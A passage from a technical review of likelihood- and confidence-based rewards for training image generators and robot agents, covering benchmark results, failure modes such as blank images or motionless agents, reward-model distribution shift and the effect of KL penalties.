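A developer could instead ask the vision-language model to score how well the picture fits the prompt. Liu and colleagues tried this with the same Qwen model and the same generator, and the trained generator did slightly worse than the original. In comparisons judged by Gemini, the trained generator's pictures won 28.0% of the time and the original's 31.3%, with the rest ties. They found that the Qwen model often gave every picture in a group the same score, so those groups provided no training signal.

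Huang and colleagues compared three ways of using a vision-language model to train BAGEL. In one, they asked the vision-language model for a score from 1 to 5. In another, they used VQAScore, the probability of an answer token, with the question "Does this figure show…?" followed by the prompt.

| Reward | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
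| Score from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Answer-token probability | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Prompt likelihood | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

The prompt-likelihood row matches the run in which BAGEL scored its own pictures. The paper does not name the models behind the other two rewards, so the comparison may not be quite fair. But even with an outside model, prompt likelihood reached 88.3, well ahead of 83.1.

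Answer-token probability may have done badly because a confident judge gives different images nearly the same score, and training can then magnify the tiny gaps, as *Pref-GRPO* found with other rewards. ORM had a similar problem, giving both pictures the same score in most of Hong and colleagues' pairs of sound and deformed pictures. In one pair, both scored 1.0. Prompt likelihood can vary more between images because it combines the probabilities of many words and seldom approaches its maximum.

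Answer-token probability may still work as a reward. Huang and colleagues also report results for DVReward, which breaks the prompt into small questions and combines the model's confidence in the answers. With the same training algorithm, it reached 88.0 on GenEval, almost the same as prompt likelihood from an outside model. On TIIF-Bench, it scored one to two points lower than prompt likelihood. Asking about one requirement at a time seems to recover most of prompt likelihood's advantage, but it makes the system more complicated.

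Combining two answer-token rewards can also improve results. Hong and colleagues trained the smaller Janus-Pro on both ORM and ArtifactReward. Compared with training on ORM alone, this raised realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.475 to 0.560 and slightly raised beauty and consistency with the prompt.

*Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) trained an image generator with a different kind of answer-token probability. Its reward model receives two images and a description, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the first image is better. This is closer to a preference model than to VQAScore. To train the reward model without human ratings, the team assumed that real images were better than those from its fine-tuned generator, and that those were better than images from the generator before fine-tuning. Because the reward model is trained to distinguish real from generated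 images, it can favour realism in a way that a reward based on a question about the prompt cannot.

### When the generator scores itself

In three of the four studies, the generator scored its own images. This requires a unified model, one that can both describe and generate images.

With BAGEL, self-scoring led to a slightly higher GenEval score than scoring by an outside Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and almost the same results on TIIF-Bench. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with OmniGen2, whose describing part has only 3 billion parameters. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 79.7 to 84.9 with self-scoring, and to 83.7 with the 30-billion-parameter model. To explain these results, the team suggests that a unified model interprets its own pictures well because its describing and generating parts share image encoders and training data.

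The differences are small, however, and each approach did better on some benchmarks. Hong, Zhang and colleagues got better results from two separate copies of Janus-Pro, one trained to generate images and the other to describe them. The copies took turns training, each using the other's likelihoods as its reward. The team's explanation is that a model that understands images better provides a better reward.

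Shared mistakes are a particular concern when a model scores its own images. If it draws oddly shaped forks and also recognises those shapes as forks, its score does not penalise them. Outside benchmarks would catch the worst cases, since their judges would not recognise the forks. They are less likely to catch mistakes common to many image models, such as overlooking an extra finger.

GvU uses the same weights to generate and score images, and these weights change during training. The reward may therefore rise partly because the model gets better at predicting the kind of prompt it trains on, even if the images stay the same. This would make the reward curve a poor measure of progress. The effect should do less harm to the training itself, because a model that predicts the text better in general would give every image in a group a similar increase in score.

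The scoring side did not clearly deteriorate. After training, five of six image-understanding scores fell slightly, while the overall score on a broader test rose from 49.76 to 49.92.

Pan and colleagues also trained a weaker version of X-Omni, which understood images about as well as the regular version but was much worse at generating them. Its GenEval score rose from 0.21 to about 0.50, a far larger gain than the regular version's. They think this suggests that the reward works best where understanding is well ahead of generation. It may also be easier to improve a poor generator.

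### Whether a larger reward model helps

Liu and colleagues expect prompt likelihood to improve automatically as better vision-language models appear. In their tests, replacing the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with an 8-billion-parameter one reduced the net win rate for Z-Image from +26.8 to +18.3 points and the final GenEval score from 0.82 to 0.77. The smaller model did slightly better on short TIIF-Bench prompts, scoring 89.1 against 88.5.

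Huang and colleagues tried a wider range of models as the reward for BAGEL.

| Reward model | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
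| Gemma 3, 12 billion, before instruction tuning | 88.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 84.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| InternVL3.5, 14 billion | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |

Both studies tested Qwen models of 8 billion and about 30 billion parameters, and both found the larger one mostly better. Surprisingly, the 235-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion one on all three measures.

PromptEcho's comparison probably overstates the value of model size. The 32-billion-parameter model wrote the training captions, and Liu and colleagues argue that the reward works better when the same model writes and scores the captions. The 8-billion-parameter model had to score another model's captions, which put it at a disadvantage unrelated to its size. The larger model also wrote the test captions used to measure the win rates.

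Huang and colleagues suspect that the largest models use more of their capacity for reasoning and following instructions, while the basic captioning ability that this reward needs has stopped improving. The Gemma results fit this. The version without instruction tuning did better than the instruction-tuned one on two measures and equally well on the third. But neither group reports repeated runs, so differences of a point or so could be chance.

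Choosing the model that predicts captions best may have a drawback. Words written in an image are good evidence of its caption, so even a perfect estimate of caption probability, like the ideal CLIP score, could reward a generator for writing the prompt in the image. A model instruction-tuned to describe what a picture depicts might be harder to exploit, even if it gives a slightly weaker training signal at first. These experiments measure how much the reward helps over a limited amount of training, not how well it holds up under longer training, which could exploit its faults.

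### Requested and unrequested lettering

Prompt likelihood can teach a generator to write the words a user asks for. Liu and colleagues trained an internal model that makes posters for online shops. They replaced the request for a description with a request to list all the marketing text in the image, sorted into titles, selling points and so on. The reward was the likelihood of the correct list. In a test on 5,000 examples, the share of posters with every character right rose from 68% to 75%.

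The judge in that test was Qwen3.5-Plus, from the same family as the reward model, so the two may misread some of the same characters. The team acknowledges that its reward may not work well when the vision-language model is bad at spotting subtle errors in text.

General training on prompts also improved lettering. BAGEL's score for text on short TIIF-Bench prompts rose from 33.0 to 67.0 with SpectraReward, and Z-Image's rose from 93.2 to 99.1 with PromptEcho. Better lettering is useful to users, but it also gives the generator the skill it would need to earn a reward by writing its prompt in the image.

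The main experiments in the four papers do not test for this. As a basic check without any training, a developer could print each prompt in black on a white page, score the page with the reward model, and compare that score with those of ordinary pictures for the same prompt. Running a text-reading program on the generator's pictures from before and after training would show whether unrequested words had become more common.

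The published results give only indirect evidence of whether generators learn to write the prompt into the picture. GenEval uses an object detector, which should not mistake the words "three benches" for benches, so the GenEval gains probably reflect real objects, but the same pictures could also have a caption in the corner. PromptEcho's training prompts run to several hundred words, few of which would fit legibly in a picture. That may make written prompts less likely, but many users write prompts of only five or ten words.

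Later reports show that unwanted lettering remains a problem with other rewards. In October, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody requested, and added a separate reward to discourage it. In November, *WeLM-Image* (2026) described a text reward that penalises any visible writing if the prompt is marked as unsuitable for it. Neither observation is specifically about prompt likelihood. But the likelihood studies did not look for unrequested text, so the lack of reports of it in those studies is weak evidence that it did not occur.

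### What the benchmarks could miss

Most of the runs may have been too short to reveal slower failures. SpectraReward's run lasted 380 steps of 512 images each, or about 195,000 images. Runs rewarded by HPS collapsed after about 1,200 steps with Janus-Pro but after only 160 in *Pref-GRPO*, so step counts are hard to compare across methods. Liu and colleagues report that their Z-Image run took about 100 hours on 32 processors.

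The best evidence of stability comes from GvU, which trained for up to 12,000 steps while its scores on three benchmarks improved steadily. That run included a KL penalty, so it doesn't show what would happen without one. All three benchmarks measure how well images match their prompts, so they would probably not detect a gradual loss of quality in other respects.

The same limitation applies to most of the other results. Gemini judged the comparisons behind PromptEcho's win rates under instructions to ignore beauty and realism, so a generator could have turned every photograph into a glossy cartoon without lowering its win rate. None of the four papers reports human ratings or a measure of how varied the pictures are. Variety needs checking because prompt likelihood favours clichés in theory, and a generator that drew every doctor with a stethoscope might score higher on these benchmarks.

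WISE rates realism and beauty as well as agreement with the prompt, so it provides a limited check on appearance. BAGEL scored 0.53 before training, 0.53 after training with an outside scorer and 0.52 after training with its own scores. When it reasoned about the prompt in words before generating the image, it scored 0.70 before training, 0.74 with the outside scorer and 0.76 with its own scores. Image quality did not obviously collapse, but better agreement with the prompt could have hidden a moderate loss of realism.

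The judges may also share some of the reward model's errors. GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o graded TIIF-Bench, another vision-language model graded DPG-Bench (a benchmark of long descriptions), and Gemini judged the comparisons for PromptEcho's win rates. Using models from different developers makes it less likely that the same exploit would work on all of them. But they perform a similar task to the reward model and probably learned from similar images and captions, so they are not fully independent. GenEval's detector works quite differently, but it favors simple, unambiguous scenes, which prompt likelihood might also encourage.

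Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prompt likelihood doesn't directly reward beauty or safety, and suggest combining it with other rewards. *WeLM-Image* similarly uses separately trained rewards for prompt agreement, beauty, lettering and natural appearance. A generator that follows prompts more closely will also follow harmful ones more closely, so Huang's team recommends safety filters, bias checks and human evaluation before anyone releases a model trained this way.

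They also point out that the reward covers only what the prompt states. A picture of "hot coffee" should perhaps show steam, but the prompt doesn't mention steam, so the reward may barely encourage it. However, steam is one of the few visible signs that coffee is hot, so it should make the word "hot" more probable. A sixth finger on the hand holding the cup may be a more worrying example, because it would hardly change the probability of any word.

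## Training runs: likelihood or confidence in the output itself

In theory, rewarding the probability of the image itself is the riskiest kind of likelihood reward, because the images with the highest probability density are blank, blurry or cartoon-like. Two groups have trained image generators on related measures, one rewarding confidence and the other uncertainty, yet both generators improved. Since 2023, researchers in robotics and games have rewarded agents for producing probable video. When this fails, the agent typically hardly moves.

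### Rewarding a generator's confidence

An exact log-density takes hundreds of network evaluations per image. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026), Kim and Cho use a cheaper measure, in a method called SOLACE. The generator makes 16 images for a prompt. SOLACE takes each image in its compressed form $z_0$ and mixes it with fresh random noise $\epsilon$:

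$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon.$$

The generator then estimates the noise from the mixture and the prompt. The smaller its error, the higher the reward:

$$S_t = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\lVert \hat\epsilon_m - \epsilon_m\rVert^2 + \delta\Big).$$

The method uses the same $K = 8$ noise samples for all 16 images and averages $S_t$ over several noise levels. The constant $\delta$ prevents a logarithm of zero.

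Estimating the noise is equivalent to estimating the clean picture, since subtracting the picture from the mixture leaves only noise. The generator does this well when the picture is close to what it would predict from the prompt. A diffusion model's variational bound on log-likelihood also sums such errors, so SOLACE's reward is closely related to the output likelihood $\log p(x \mid c)$, though it weights the errors differently. It should therefore have the same weakness. A blank picture is very easy to estimate, and each halving of the error adds about 0.69 to the reward until the error is as small as $\delta$.

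Kim and Cho trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way for 2,000 steps. They also applied SOLACE to copies of the generator already trained on another reward. The table shows scores before and after SOLACE. Text accuracy is the share of requested lettering that a text-reading program found in the picture.

| Earlier reward | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 22.34 → 22.41 |
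| GenEval | 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.71 | 22.51 → 22.50 |
| Text accuracy | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 22.41 → 22.45 |
| PickScore | 0.54 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 23.50 → 22.73 |

In a 40-person study, participants preferred the pictures from the first of these SOLACE runs to the original generator's, both for appearance and for agreement with the prompt.

In the last row, training on PickScore had lowered GenEval from 0.65 to 0.54, and SOLACE then raised it to 0.77, higher than SOLACE reached on the untrained generator. But SOLACE also removed about two-thirds of the gain in PickScore, a larger loss than the "mild trade-offs" Kim and Cho describe. They applied the two rewards one after the other, so the result doesn't show what combining them in a single run would do.

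The results were weaker elsewhere. With FLUX.1-dev, GenEval stayed at 0.66 while text accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.65. When Kim and Cho trained and tested Stable Diffusion at 1024 by 1024 pixels, GenEval rose slightly, but the aesthetic score fell from 5.98 to 5.38 and ImageReward fell from 1.15 to 0.93. PickScore rose in the same test, so the evidence on appearance is mixed. A loss of detail could explain both declines, but nobody measured detail directly.

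### When confidence produced blank pictures

Some of Kim and Cho's runs failed in the way the density argument predicts. The average confidence rose sharply, and then the generator produced blank or textureless images. This happened when they trained on more than the last 60% of the denoising steps, and also when they made the candidate images without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that pushes each denoising step further towards the prompt. A KL penalty alone did not prevent the collapse. That fits the earlier calculation, in which a KL penalty only limited how far a likelihood reward could sharpen the distribution.

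Even with those precautions, the method was sensitive to its settings. When the group size increased from 16 to 32 images, GenEval was 0.61 and text accuracy was 0.51, both worse than before training, and ImageReward fell from 0.84 to 0.16. Kim and Cho attribute this to having fewer different prompts in each batch.

The main run improved the generator instead of blanking its pictures, probably in part because low confidence is a fair sign of a botched picture when all the pictures are ordinary samples. When Kim and Cho generated images in 10 steps without guidance, the average confidence was 0.31. It rose to 0.52 with guidance and to 0.98 with guidance and 20 steps, and the pictures got better in the same order. Training can therefore improve the generator by making its worst pictures rarer, long before it reaches the blank ones. Another experiment supports this, in which the team stopped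 penalising images with below-average confidence and only reinforced the others. GenEval still reached 0.69, but text accuracy rose only to 0.62.

Guidance and the restriction to later steps also limit what training can change. The early steps largely determine a picture's layout, and Kim and Cho found them the easiest to exploit. Sampling with guidance keeps the candidates close to the prompt, while the reward comes from the generator without guidance. The reward is also conditional on the prompt, so a blank picture is less probable under "two cats on a red sofa" than with no prompt. This conditioning gives only limited protection, since the runs that collapsed also used it.

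The main run did not reduce variety. Across 64 images for each of 50 prompts, the average distance between CLIP vectors went from 0.952 to 0.955. For prompts with rare combinations of things, the CLIP score stayed at about 0.275. The video generator Wan2.1 also kept producing movement after SOLACE training. It improved slightly on VBench's Dynamic Degree, the measure that had fallen almost to zero under some VideoAlign rewards. One reason may be that the original generator was trained on moving video, so a still clip isn't necessarily the most likely output for a prompt about movement.

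The reward came from the current version of the generator throughout training. Using a frozen copy of the original instead produced smaller gains, with GenEval at 0.69 and text accuracy at 0.61. Kim and Cho suggest that a better generator scores its own pictures more accurately. But, as with GvU, the reward curve is a poor measure of progress because the model that computes the reward keeps changing.

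### An older case: score distillation

Kim and Cho took their idea from score distillation, which makes 3D objects with an ordinary image generator. The method renders an object from some angle, adds noise to the rendering, and uses the generator to estimate that noise. It then adjusts the object to make its renderings more likely under the generator, given the prompt. After many repetitions from different angles, the object settles where its renderings have a high density. The method has no sampling step to keep the object in the typical set.

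Objects made this way are known for smooth surfaces and oversaturated colours. The density argument predicts the smoothness, but less obviously the colours, since higher contrast lowered an image's density in Guth and colleagues' measurements. The colours more likely come from the strong guidance that score distillation commonly uses. Guidance extrapolates from the generator's prediction without the prompt past its prediction with the prompt, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures of the prompt from other pictures. The result, like the birthday party with paper hats, is a caricature of the prompt rather than a typical example.

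### Rewarding uncertainty instead

Chen, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *IRIS*, did the opposite and rewarded a generator for being unsure. They used Janus-Pro and had it write a short description of each picture before generating it. Before each token, the model spreads its probability over a vocabulary $V$. The team measures certainty by how far this distribution $\pi$ is from the uniform one $U$:

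$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,\pi) = -\log|V| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\log \pi(v).$$

For a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have a certainty of 2.08, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have a certainty of 0.12. Certainty depends on the whole distribution and not on which token the model picks, so it measures confidence rather than the likelihood of the finished picture.

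The researchers found that a language model's certainty rose when they trained it on correct answers to mathematics problems, but Janus-Pro's certainty about image tokens fell when they trained it on a mixture of four image rewards. They therefore used negative certainty as the only reward, for both the description and the picture, and trained for 800 steps.

The one-billion-parameter model's overall score on WISE rose from 0.278 to 0.376, and its score on T2I-CompBench, a test of colours, shapes and positions, rose from 0.334 to 0.378. These gains nearly matched those from the mixture of four rewards. In a study with 15 people and 100 prompts, participants chose the picture from IRIS 45% of the time, the one from the four-reward model 42%, and the one from the original model 13%.

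The larger Janus-Pro gained much less, with its overall WISE score rising from 0.469 to 0.471. Its beauty score improved, but its images matched the prompt slightly less well. Its realism score rose from 0.547 to 0.571, whereas training on HPS had lowered it.

As predicted, rewarding certainty about the image made the pictures simple and uniform, and all four image measures dropped quickly. This is the most direct test of whether image certainty should be rewarded or penalized, because the team changed nothing else. Pictures made with low certainty had more detail and richer scenes, and people preferred them.

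Uncertainty isn't a safe target either, because the most uncertain generator picks tokens at random. When Chen and colleagues maximised uncertainty by following its gradient instead of using GRPO, the images became meaningless within a few hundred steps. They think GRPO held up better because it only reinforces the most uncertain of the images the generator already makes. That is a plausible explanation for 800 steps, but GRPO could still fail in a longer run.

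The written description also matters. When the team rewarded uncertainty only in the image tokens, results were good at first but got worse after about 200 steps. Rewarding it only in the description had little effect. When the team rewarded both, the descriptions became longer and more vivid, which gave the model more detail to draw from. Some of the improvement may come from better descriptions rather than a change in how the model draws.

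### Why the two image results don't contradict each other

SOLACE and IRIS measure different kinds of confidence, which is why SOLACE appears to show that confidence is good for images and IRIS that it is bad. A distorted face may be hard to reconstruct from noise, which lowers SOLACE's reward. IRIS measures certainty about the next token, which is high wherever the next patch is easy to guess, as in a plain wall, and doesn't test whether the finished face makes sense.

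The generators differed too. Janus-Pro's certainty fell even when trained on outside rewards, so its pictures were probably plainer than people wanted to begin with. For such a generator, more uncertainty can mean more detail. Stable Diffusion may have struggled more with garbled letters and missing objects, which lower confidence.

In both studies, the reward was useful over a limited range, but pushing it too far produced blank pictures when the reward was confidence and meaningless ones when it was uncertainty. Neither study used an exact log-density, and success with these measures does not show that a generator could safely maximise one.

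### Agents rewarded for probable video

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, brought output likelihood to games and robots with a method called VIPER. They first train a video model on recordings of experts doing a task. An agent then learns the task by trial and error, and earns more when its next frame is probable given the last few:

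$$r_t = \log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{t-k},\dots,x_t) + \beta\, r^{\text{explore}}_t.$$

The second term is an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. It is included because the agent is meant to match the distribution of expert videos rather than find the single most probable one. Matching a distribution requires both likelihood and variety, as in a KL penalty. The variety term is hard to compute, so the bonus is used in its place.

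VIPER successfully trained agents on 28 tasks without using the tasks' own rewards. On 15 simulated control tasks, such as making a figure walk, its agents came close to expert performance. On seven Atari games, they did almost as well as an agent trained on the game's score. On six robot-arm tasks, they did better than an agent trained on the task's own reward, which arrives only after a long series of correct actions. VIPER also taught one robot arm a task that the video model's training videos showed only with a different arm.

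On the control tasks, the agent's behaviour collapsed without the bonus ($\beta = 0$) and improved as the bonus grew to equal weight. These results support the density argument against rewarding likelihood without variety.

### Why probable behaviour was often good behaviour

Likelihood did much better here than the theory of image density would suggest because a simulator, not the agent, draws the frames. The simulator always includes the full background, so the agent cannot produce a blank or blurred picture. It can only choose among the things that can happen in the scene.

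The other feature is that an expert's next frame is usually easy to predict from the previous ones. The more closely the past determines the next frame, the less the most probable video differs from a typical one. For example, a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time produces its most probable sequence, all heads, in about 90% of runs of 100 tosses, while the earlier coin, with its 60% chance of heads, would practically never do so. A text prompt such as "a birthday party" determines far less of the video, so the most probable video can differ more from a typical one.

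The agent can still exploit scenes in which nothing happens, and VIPER failed this way on robot-arm tasks. Its video model at first gave high likelihoods to recordings without movement, and the trained agents rarely moved or touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues suspect this happened because the arm starts slowly in the expert recordings, so neighbouring frames hardly differ. They fixed the problem by using only every fourth frame.

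An invented example shows how this can help. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a resting arm staying at rest in the next frame, and 0.7 to a moving arm's next position. The reward per frame is −0.11 for resting and −0.36 for moving, so the agent rests. Over four frames, the probability of staying at rest falls to $0.9^4$, or 0.66, and the reward for resting falls to −0.42. If the model still predicts the moving arm's position with probability 0.7, moving now gets the higher reward, at −0.36.

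Agents also often ended up in a fixed pose when the team replaced the video model with one that predicts a single future instead of a range of possible ones. The researchers warn that if the recordings contain much randomness, an agent may seek out the situations that are easiest for the model to predict, even if they don't help with the task.

Details irrelevant to the task can also affect the agent's behavior. In the expert recordings of Pong, the opponent's score was always zero. Once the opponent scored a point, the agent tended to behave erratically, because the model had not been trained on any other score. Hiding the scoreboard made the agents more stable.

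### Rewarding predictable situations

*Diffusion Reward*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), replaces likelihood with a measure of certainty. A video diffusion model, again trained on expert recordings, generates the next frame from the last two. The reward estimates the model's certainty about that generated frame, without using the agent's actual next frame. The method assumes that the model's predictions vary less after expert-like behaviour than after unfamiliar behaviour, and measurements on seven robot tasks mostly confirmed this.

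The complete reward adds a novelty bonus and the task's own reward for success:

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,r^{\text{certainty}} + \alpha\, r^{\text{novelty}} + r^{\text{task}}.$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.95 on nine of ten tasks, so the certainty term had a weight of 0.05. The terms have different scales, so the weights don't give their exact shares. In tests on two difficult tasks, opening a door and using a hammer, performance fell sharply with much more or much less novelty. With too little novelty, the agent could get stuck in predictable but incomplete behaviour. The tenth task, turning a pen in a robot hand, needed no novelty bonus because the bonus encouraged the hand to drop the pen.

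Diffusion Reward beat the best competing method by 38% on seven tasks with a robot gripper and by 35% on three tasks with a robot hand. It also beat VIPER, whose likelihoods fell sharply on expert recordings of tasks outside the video model's training data. Every method also received the task's own reward, so these results show that rewarding certainty can speed up learning, but they don't show that certainty could define the task without that reward.

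Later tests by other groups are much less favourable. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) added several learned rewards to the tasks' own rewards and trained every agent with the same algorithm. The table gives the final success rates on two sets of simulated robot tasks. ReWiND estimates how far a task has progressed, and DiTaR is the team's own method.

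| Learned reward | MetaWorld, 12 tasks (%) | ManiSkill, 4 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| VIPER | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1 | 30.8 |
| ReWiND | 65.2 | 55.0 |
| DiTaR | 94.3 | 87.5 |

Adding VIPER or Diffusion Reward gave worse results than adding nothing. The team had an interest in DiTaR's success and ran the older methods itself, perhaps not with the best settings for each. Even so, a drop from 57% to 13% suggests that the earlier gains depend heavily on the set-up.

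The same team found a likely cause. Shifting the camera slightly in expert recordings changed VIPER's reward by 45% and Diffusion Reward's by 43%, though the robot's actions were the same. Shuffling neighbouring frames, which disrupts the action, lowered the rewards by only 10% and 0.6%. The likelihood is calculated for the whole frame, so it depends on lighting and background as well as the few pixels that matter to the task.

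*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows an agent trained with Diffusion Reward failing to move a puck to a target. The agent grasped the puck, then carried it away from the target. This is a single example, but an expert recording would also contain grasping and carrying.

### Rewarding change instead of fit

In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained one model on successful demonstrations and used it to score 400 recordings of a real robot in two ways. One score was the model's denoising energy, a direct measure of how well the model fits a recording. The other compared the actual change over half a second with the change the model predicted, in both direction and size.

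The measure was the probability that a score ranks a random successful recording above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The comparison of changes scored 0.95. Denoising energy scored 0.46 overall and averaged 0.27 within single tasks, so it tended to rank failures above successes. This may be partly because a stalled robot is easy to predict. But 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all the failures came from a trained controller, so the energy score may partly reflect a difference between human and machine movement.

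DiTaR also uses a model's fit, but it rewards only an increase. If $\phi_t$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the latest movement fits the learned task, the reward is

$$r_t = \phi_t - \phi_{t-\Delta t}.$$

An agent that holds still in a predictable position keeps the same $\phi$ and gets no further reward, whereas VIPER would reward it again at every frame. Using $\phi_t$ itself as the reward slowed learning on several tasks. DiTaR also computes the score from features meant to leave out lighting and background, and success on MetaWorld fell from 94.3% to 67.2% without those features. Li and colleagues still had to keep the task's own reward for success, so even their version of the model's fit isn't enough by itself to determine when the task is done.

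## Distribution shift during training, and what limits the damage

A reward model can score ordinary images accurately and still become unreliable during training. Developers usually check it on photographs or on samples from existing generators, but training changes the generator, so its images drift away from the ones the reward model learned from. This distribution shift makes high-scoring images more common, including those that the reward model overrates.

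### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose one in every 10,000 images from the starting generator is an exploit, meaning that the reward model wrongly scores it 1 unit higher than ordinary images, which all score the same.

Choosing the best of 64 samples rarely finds the exploit. A batch contains at least one with probability $1-0.9999^{64}$, or about 0.6%. Training under a KL penalty can be much worse, because the ideal policy multiplies each image's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the extra unit makes the exploit $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more common relative to everything else. Its share of the output becomes

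$$\frac{0.0001\,e^{10}}{0.0001\,e^{10}+0.9999}\approx 0.69.$$

The reward model is wrong 69% of the time on the trained generator's images, but a test on the starting generator's images would have shown an error rate of only 0.01%.

The outcome depends heavily on $\beta$. Doubling it to 0.2 cuts the exploit's share to 1.5%, and halving it to 0.05 raises the share to almost 100%. A developer who doesn't know how rare the exploit is, or how much reward it gets, has no good way to choose between these values in advance. A real run may also stop well short of the ideal policy. At 512 images per step, the generator would at first produce about one exploit every twenty steps, and training on each one could make similar images only slightly more likely.

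Selection inflates scores even without such exploits. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the share of each extra point that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, that share is 80%. Quality then rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues did measure falls in quality, which they attribute mainly to reward models failing on text unlike their training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

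### Overoptimisation curves from language models

The standard measurements of this effect come from text. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked what the large one thought of the results. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

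$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The team chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and then tested it on up to 60,000.

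Larger reward models and more training data slowed the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move given the amount of preference data. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true quality is at most

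$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $p$ the fraction of all responses relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ the spread of true quality. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit. Ten times as much data raises the useful distance by only 2.3 nats. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted the predicted pattern closely.

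Both papers study only language models. The curves probably have the same shape for images, since HPS runs have shown the same rise and fall in related scores, but the numbers may differ. Prompt likelihood uses no preference comparisons, so the formula gives no distance limit for it.

### KL penalties

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two rewards, a text-reading program for 600 steps and the GenEval detector for 2,000. The table compares training with no penalty, with an ordinary KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), and with the paper's own method, GARDO. No run used PickScore or HPSv3 in training. Only GARDO took variety into account, by giving extra weight to good images that differ from the others.

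| Reward | Method | Score on the reward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original generator | 0.58 text, 0.63 GenEval | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text accuracy | No penalty | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text accuracy | KL penalty | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text accuracy | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval | No penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
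| GenEval | KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty prevented nearly all the measured damage, but the generator learned less in the same number of steps. The penalty can also block useful new abilities. In another experiment, a generator trained to draw one to nine objects was tested on drawing ten. It succeeded 1% of the time before training. After training, it succeeded 28% of the time with no penalty, 27% with $\beta = 0.01$ and 9% with $\beta = 0.04$.

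A badly chosen penalty can remove most of the benefit of training. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), training Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore raised the score from 21.70 to 22.82 without a penalty, but only to 21.84 with one. The paper describes the penalty as hard to tune, because a large one prevents learning and a small one doesn't prevent reward hacking.

Gao and colleagues found that in text, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance from the starting model, true quality was the same with or without the penalty. The image experiments by He and colleagues compare runs after equal numbers of steps, not at equal distances, so they don't show whether the penalty does more for images than stopping early would.

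### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO, the method in the table, applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest uncertainty, about 10% of them. An image's uncertainty is its percentile rank on the reward minus its average percentile rank on two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For example, an image that beats 95% of its batch on the reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.95 minus 0.25, or 0.70, which would probably be among the highest in the batch.

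The method also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the generator whenever the two drift too far apart, or after a set number of steps. This lets the generator keep improving without the penalty growing indefinitely.

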